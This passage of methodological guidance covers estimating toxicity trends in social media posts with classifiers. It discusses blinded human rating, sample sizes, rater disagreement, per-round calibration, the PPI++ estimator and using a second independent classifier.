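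Freezing and rescoring stop the classifier from changing, but they don't account for changes in the posts, so people also have to read and rate a sample. The researchers should draw random posts from every round, including posts that the classifier didn't flag, and shuffle them so that the raters can't tell which round or experimental condition a post came from. Otherwise, raters who expect toxicity to grow may rate later posts as more toxic. Shuffling also prevents a gradual change in the raters' standards from looking like a trend in toxicity.

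If 2% of posts are toxic, researchers can estimate the share to within one percentage point by labelling about 750 random posts. To get the same precision from the correction formula with the classifier in the table, they would have to label about 3,100 harmless posts just to estimate the classifier's specificity. The formula saves labour only if researchers can reuse one set of labels across many rounds, and that assumption is in doubt. Researchers who label random posts directly need about 1,100 in each of two rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%.

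Corrected estimates also depend on which human raters the classifier is checked against. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) used human labels to correct a model's classification of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency. The model had labelled 23.3% of posts educational. The corrected figure was 12.7% when one annotator's labels were treated as the truth and 24.0% when the other's were. People probably disagree even more about what is toxic than about what is educational, so a study should report whether any trend in toxicity holds for each rater separately.

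With labels from every round, researchers can also calibrate the classifier separately for each round. They should report its sensitivity and specificity for each round, because a change in either is a warning sign. The standard correction becomes very imprecise when it uses separate error rates for each round. In Fiedler's biology test, separate calibration moved the estimate close to zero, but the confidence interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

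A method called PPI++ copes better. It starts from the human labels and uses the classifier only to adjust them:

estimated share = toxic share in the labelled sample + λ × (flagged share of all posts − flagged share of the sample)

Suppose raters find that 4% of a round's sample is toxic, and the classifier flags 9% of the sample but only 8% of all posts. The sample seems to contain slightly too many toxic posts. With λ at 0.4, about the best value for the classifier in the table, the estimate falls from 4% to 3.6%. If the classifier is useless, the best λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. PPI++ was the most reliable method Fiedler tried, but it still put Gemma's lead in biology at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

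Finally, researchers should score every round with a second, unrelated classifier. Detoxify is a poor choice to pair with Perspective, since both were trained on Jigsaw's data and may make the same errors. A language model given its own written definition of toxicity would be better. If a system uses one classifier to filter or select posts, researchers should measure the result only with the other. When the two trends diverge, people should first read the posts on which the classifiers disagree.
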